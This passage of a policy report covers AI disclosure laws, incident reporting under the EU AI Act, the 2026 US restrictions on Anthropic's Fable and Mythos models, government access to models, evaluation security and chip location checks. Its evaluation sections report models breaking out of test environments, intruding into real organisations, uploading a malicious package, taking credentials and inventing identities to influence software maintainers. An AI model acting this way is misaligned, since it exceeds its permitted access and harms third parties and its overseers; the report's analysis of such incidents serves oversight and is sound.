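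Published commitments also let people notice when a company weakens them. Under the state laws, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Employees, customers and journalists can then question the justification, and the disclosure gives almost no help to someone who wants to misuse the model.

The state laws require summaries of results but do not prescribe which results or how to measure them, so they do not guarantee figures as useful as the three hours in this example. A company can comply with a paragraph stating that it tested its safeguards and found them adequate, provided this is not misleading. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make them easier to collect but will not make different companies' tests comparable.

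### Redactions and the charge of avoiding oversight

The state laws let developers redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years.

This gives a company a lot of discretion. It may have both a real security reason and a commercial one for removing a paragraph, and a reader cannot tell which mattered more. In California and New York, no outsider routinely compares the published version with the original. The five-year rule can help investigators who obtain the original after something goes wrong, but not a customer choosing a model today.

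Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use protective technologies to avoid or shape regulation. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding the burden of an existing law and changing what the law will be. One of their examples of avoidance is end-to-end encryption, which protects users but also saves a messaging company the expense of answering official requests for messages it cannot read. During consultations on the AI Act, Google told the EU that prioritizing privacy technologies would make it difficult to provide direct access to datasets.

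Yew and Judge include safety testing among their examples of changing the law. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the immaturity of AI evaluation "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point in 2023, urging governments to help evaluation methods mature. Yew and Judge think such arguments steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

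SB 53 partly supports this criticism. Its preamble says that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets each company decide what its framework should contain. But the preamble also notes that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. The law went beyond voluntary practice by making reporting compulsory and banning false statements.

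Yew and Judge do not claim that the protective technologies are necessarily ineffective, and a security argument can be correct even if it also suits the company. A better test of a redaction is whether an attacker could use the missing detail. An attacker could easily use the wording of a prompt that defeats a filter, but mostly could not use the number of hours testers needed to find it or the fact that a company skipped a planned test. A company could still redact some of these facts as trade secrets, since the laws allow redactions for that reason as well as for security.

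Independent reviewers can apply such a test only if they see the original. The AI Office can compare a company's full report with its public summary, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor will be able to check what a developer has blacked out. The Illinois law does not expressly require auditors to judge whether each redaction was necessary. But they must report material departures from the section containing the redaction rule, so an unjustified redaction could count as one.

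### OpenAI's reports to the AI Office

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and reported it to the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Other companies can learn from a public account that the same thing could happen to them, and a confidential report can include technical details that would be dangerous to publish.

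The confidential channel works only if the company decides that an incident is serious enough to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had not formally reported another incident in May, when its agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers disclosed the incident in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

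OpenAI also did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. It had some grounds for this. The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but is not entirely clear about how serious they must be. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the code OpenAI signed sets deadlines for several kinds of harm, but not for this kind of event. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company then revealed six more cases and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

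The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, and in October it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a press report that the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). If it does not, the office will depend largely on what companies choose to disclose.

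The American state laws probably would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. They count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury in certain ways, causes catastrophic harm, or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is killed or hurt as a result. The EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

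The narrow definition spares companies from reporting minor events, but it should not exclude the theft of model weights. A thief can remove the model's safeguards, and any resulting injury may come months later or be impossible to trace to the stolen copy. A confidential report soon after the theft would not help attackers, and it would give officials time to warn the people most likely to be harmed.

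## Government control of and access to advanced models and chips, 2025 to 2026

State disclosure laws let officials read about a model's dangers. In June 2026 the US government went further, asking AI developers to let officials use their most capable models before release and, ten days later, ordering Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its models.

### The June 2026 orders

President Trump signed the first order on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets up a voluntary scheme. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity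 and insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access misuses it).

The order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the order does not change the government's other powers, including the Commerce Department's power under export law to require a licence for a particular product.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable, which has strong safeguards, to the public. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

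On the afternoon of June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Its less capable models stayed available.

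| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A small number of partners |
| June 12 | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| June 26 | Nobody outside Anthropic | More than 100 US institutions |
| July 1 | The public | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke these commitments.

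OpenAI also came under pressure, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well the government is required to protect the models it receives.

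### The disputed reasons

The government acted after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the method gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws.

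Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight completed it. If this account is accurate, the order did not keep this particular ability from anyone.

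Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings also thought they were harmless, and said the testers had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". The government has not published evidence for its more alarming description.

The bypass also does not explain why the order singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same prompts. Another reported concern fits better. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers suspected the administration was punishing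 Anthropic for its dispute with the Defense Department. The order may also have singled out foreigners simply because Commerce used export law, which let it act at once by sending a letter to one company but only covers transfers abroad or to foreigners.

It is unclear whether export law covers this kind of use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt never receives the model's weights or source code, and that Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on a huge number of that model's answers, a practice called distillation. A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23.

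### Whether defenders and safety staff lost access

Anthropic's foreign employees lost lawful access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days. Rozenshtein warned that such a ban might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick's letter of June 26 let the employees use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor, so they could not use Fable 5 until he withdrew the controls on June 30. Nobody has published how many of them worked on safety or which work they had to stop. Some safety work clearly continued, because Anthropic built a new filter during the suspension.

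The effect on outside defenders is better documented. On June 14 more than a hundred security and technology executives wrote to the administration that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered defenders at international partners. These defenders had to wait longer to regain access than the American institutions on Lutnick's list, and Anthropic was still arranging to restore it on June 30.

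The practical loss was probably smaller than the executives' letter implied. Mythos 5 had been available for only three days, and about 200 organisations reportedly kept an older version, Mythos Preview, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The older version was already very useful. Anthropic said it had helped find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities between April and late May, and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing the model. Nobody has linked an attack to a flaw that defenders missed during the suspension.

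The order also had one benefit for safety. Anthropic's new filter blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which hinders defenders and other programmers.

### How far the encryption comparison goes

Critics quickly compared the order to the encryption export limits of the 1990s. Kahn quotes a security researcher who said that earlier attempts to restrict software exports had generally failed. The order also spread to Americans much as the export limits had. Many companies could not afford separate domestic and export editions, so Americans received export-grade encryption too. Americans lost Fable because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

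But the encryption limits capped the strength of a protection, while the June order restricted who could use a capability and did not require Anthropic to weaken any safeguards. An eavesdropper could break the encryption in a foreign customer's 40-bit browser. Being without Fable created no new vulnerabilities in a customer's systems, though it might have slowed the discovery of existing ones.

The two also differ in how easily a government can undo them. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observes that export powers were designed for separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas Fable is a service that people can use at any time. Anthropic restored access to Fable the day after the controls ended, and the order left no lasting change in the model, while the export ciphers stayed in servers for fifteen years after companies could drop them.

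A different order could come closer to the old encryption export limits if it let a company sell a security model abroad only after reducing the model's ability to repair software. Foreign customers would then get weaker protection by law. So would ordinary users if officials made a company remove safeguards from a model they use.

### What a leak would expose

When a government or evaluator gets access to a model, the danger depends on the kind of access. The table starts with the least damaging kind.

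| Access | What a leak could expose | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The model's abilities, with its safeguards in place | Close the account |
| Version with safeguards off | Dangerous abilities, for as long as the access lasts | Close the account, but not take back the answers |
| Internal records | Safeguard designs, unfixed flaws, users' conversations | Fix the flaws, but not recall the documents |
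| Weights | The whole model, permanently | Nothing that would disable the copy |

The middle two could swap places. A day's access to an unrestricted hacking model might do more harm than old test results, but less than a full list of ways to bypass a popular model's filters. Records can also contain private data. Anthropic requires customers' Fable data to be stored for 30 days so that it can investigate bypasses, and a reviewer who could search those logs could read the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

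Giving a government query access to a model is less risky than giving it the weights. An evaluator who sends prompts to a model on the developer's computers has no copy to lose. There is still some risk of distillation, in which someone trains another model on the responses, but this takes a great many queries, which the developer can notice and limit. A government that holds the weights has to protect them as well as the developer does, for as long as the model remains dangerous.

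Outsiders have gained access to a restricted model through an evaluator in one publicly known case. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and found the model partly by using data from a breach at another company.

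The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic would not notice the group. Anthropic said it had no sign that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's systems. It later revoked the access, according to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased models, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

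No law had required Anthropic to give the contractor access, so no rule weakened a safeguard here. But the group used an account to reach the model without having to defeat its safeguards or break into Anthropic, and a mandatory programme with many evaluators would create many more such accounts. Anthropic could end the access because the model stayed on servers the company could cut off.

### Testing with the safeguards off

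Evaluators sometimes need a model without its usual filters because a refusal may hide what the model can do. If the test is too restrictive, it may miss a dangerous ability, and the developer might release the model with weak safeguards. More access also helps evaluators avoid overestimating a danger.

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported testing two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off. Both broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

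The network had no defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended, so the result does not show that either model could do the same to any real company. But the institute thought the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's framework. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The developer has a commercial reason to avoid such a rating, so outside checks matter. The test also indicates what a thief with the weights could do, which a test of the public version could not.

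Removing safeguards makes accidents more likely. In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them its models had broken into a total of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests ran without the filters and monitoring it uses for public models, although the models had kept their safety training. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluator, was connected to the internet by mistake.

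In one run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked all of this. Anthropic at first saw the incidents mainly as an operational failure, but by September it had judged the models' behaviour misaligned and disclosed a fourth case.

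Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also got into outside organisations' systems during tests with Irregular. Irregular replied that this was neither a "sandbox escape" nor a sophisticated attack, and that no problems remained unresolved. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. When several developers rely on one evaluator, the same mistake can affect all of them.

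During a routine test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence people who maintain open-source software. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence*, the institute found that the attempts failed and caused no real-world harm, and that no model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment for the test. The institute worked with the software site GitHub to remove what the model had left there and to notify the people it had contacted. In October the institute described changes to the security of its tests and said more work remained.

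In all these incidents the danger came from the model being tested, whereas in April it came from people using a borrowed account. To guard against the model, evaluators need to check every possible route to the internet before a test, watch the model's actions as they happen, and specify exactly which systems it may attack. They also need accounts that expire, strong login checks and close attention to who is using the accounts. The safest arrangement is probably to run the model on the developer's computers, inside a network that both sides have checked, so that evaluators can measure the model's abilities without having its weights.

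The June order may have made developers less willing to cooperate. An anonymous lawyer told Bloomberg Government that developers have little reason to volunteer their next model if they believe the government's testing is inaccurate and see it lead to such drastic action. Anthropic instead promised the government more early access, though it had little choice.

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a pre-release test by the UK institute. Such access is voluntary, and this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access, and that British officials saw a wider protectionist shift. Anthropic had not given a reason, so any link to the June order is a guess.

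### The EU's power to demand access

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to require access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. It can do so to investigate a serious risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel, or to check whether a developer complies with the AI Act if the documents it has requested are not enough. A developer that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's watermarking rule. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

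The Act lets the office ask for access through the interface that business customers use, or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not expressly mention model weights or a version with safeguards turned off. The quoted phrase may be broad enough to cover both, but a careful regulator would rarely need a copy of the weights, because it could run almost any test on the developer's computers. The EU's code of practice also expects companies to give outside evaluators appropriate access, without clearly defining what counts as appropriate.

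In October, the office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission has also negotiated access instead of ordering it. On June 1, before it had these powers, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

A compulsory power has a clear advantage over a voluntary one, because the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. But if the office used its power to collect models or source code in Brussels, it would hold material even more valuable to thieves than the confidential reports it already receives. The law leaves that choice to the office, so the risk will depend largely on how its staff and experts carry out their tests.

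### Location checks in AI chips

The United States also restricts exports of the chips that train and run advanced models. Smugglers get around the limits by buying chips in one country and moving them to another. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The wide range shows how little officials know about where chips go after a sale.

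In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. The bill would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location, and to report to the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it. It would also order a study of further security mechanisms. The bill would not require a remote shut-off, but one of its House sponsors, Bill Foster, had said he also wanted unlicensed chips to be unable to start.

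Congress did not pass the bill in 2025. In early December 2026, Congress had not finished the annual defence bill and was considering stricter chip controls for it. It was uncertain whether a location requirement would become law.

China reacted to American proposals for tracking chips long before any such law existed. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking but published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. They also wanted to promote Chinese chips, so the American proposals may have been partly a pretext. Still, the episode shows that a proposal alone can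 give customers reason to distrust a product.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, objected a few days later that a built-in shut-off or secret access would give hackers and hostile states a single point to attack, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He did not object to optional software that reports a device's condition with the owner's knowledge. Nvidia earns a great deal from foreign sales and has its own reasons to oppose export enforcement. But his distinction between reporting and control is useful because it separates the designs that could do serious damage from those that mostly could not.

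### How a location check could limit the damage

The best-known design checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server, rather than by using satellite signals, which are easy to fake. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies in *t* milliseconds can be at most 150 × *t* km away.

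Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in Malaysia. A server in Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a message and receives a reply within 10 milliseconds. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. The nearest Chinese province is about 1,900 km away, so the chip is not in China. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The check doesn't reveal a street address, and the server doesn't need to see what the chip is computing.

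The weak point is the secret key. Someone who extracted it could put it in a small device near the server, and the device would respond in place of a chip in China. The check also cannot identify who is using the chip over the internet.

A shut-off is more dangerous, although how dangerous depends largely on how it works. In one proposal, a chip needs a new signed licence from time to time and slows down or stops without it. In a cruder design, the chip stops when it receives a command.

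| Design | What a stolen key would allow | What else could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Hiding where one chip is | A slow network could make an honest owner look suspicious |
| Expiring licence | Keeping smuggled chips running | Chips could stop if the licensing service failed |
| Stop command | Turning off every chip that accepts the key | A government could use it in a trade dispute |

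Only the stop command lets a thief turn off other people's chips directly. With expiring licences, an attacker would have to keep the licensing service offline until the licences ran out, and long licences would give the operator time to repair it. Requiring signatures from several organisations would make either kind of shut-off harder to abuse, but would also add complexity.

A location check needs none of these powers. Its designers can keep it separate from the parts of the chip that run programs, so that someone who breaks into it learns roughly where the chip is but cannot stop it or read its data. They can also publish the design and let owners see every message it sends. In December 2025 Nvidia announced similar software, which is optional for customers. It can estimate a chip's location from communication delays and, according to Nvidia, cannot control the chip. Smugglers would not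 install an optional tool, so a law would have to make the check compulsory to enforce export limits.

If a compulsory check were built into hardware, any flaw in it could last for years, because data centres keep expensive chips for as long as they are worth running. A check in replaceable software would be easier to fix, but also easier for a smuggler to remove.
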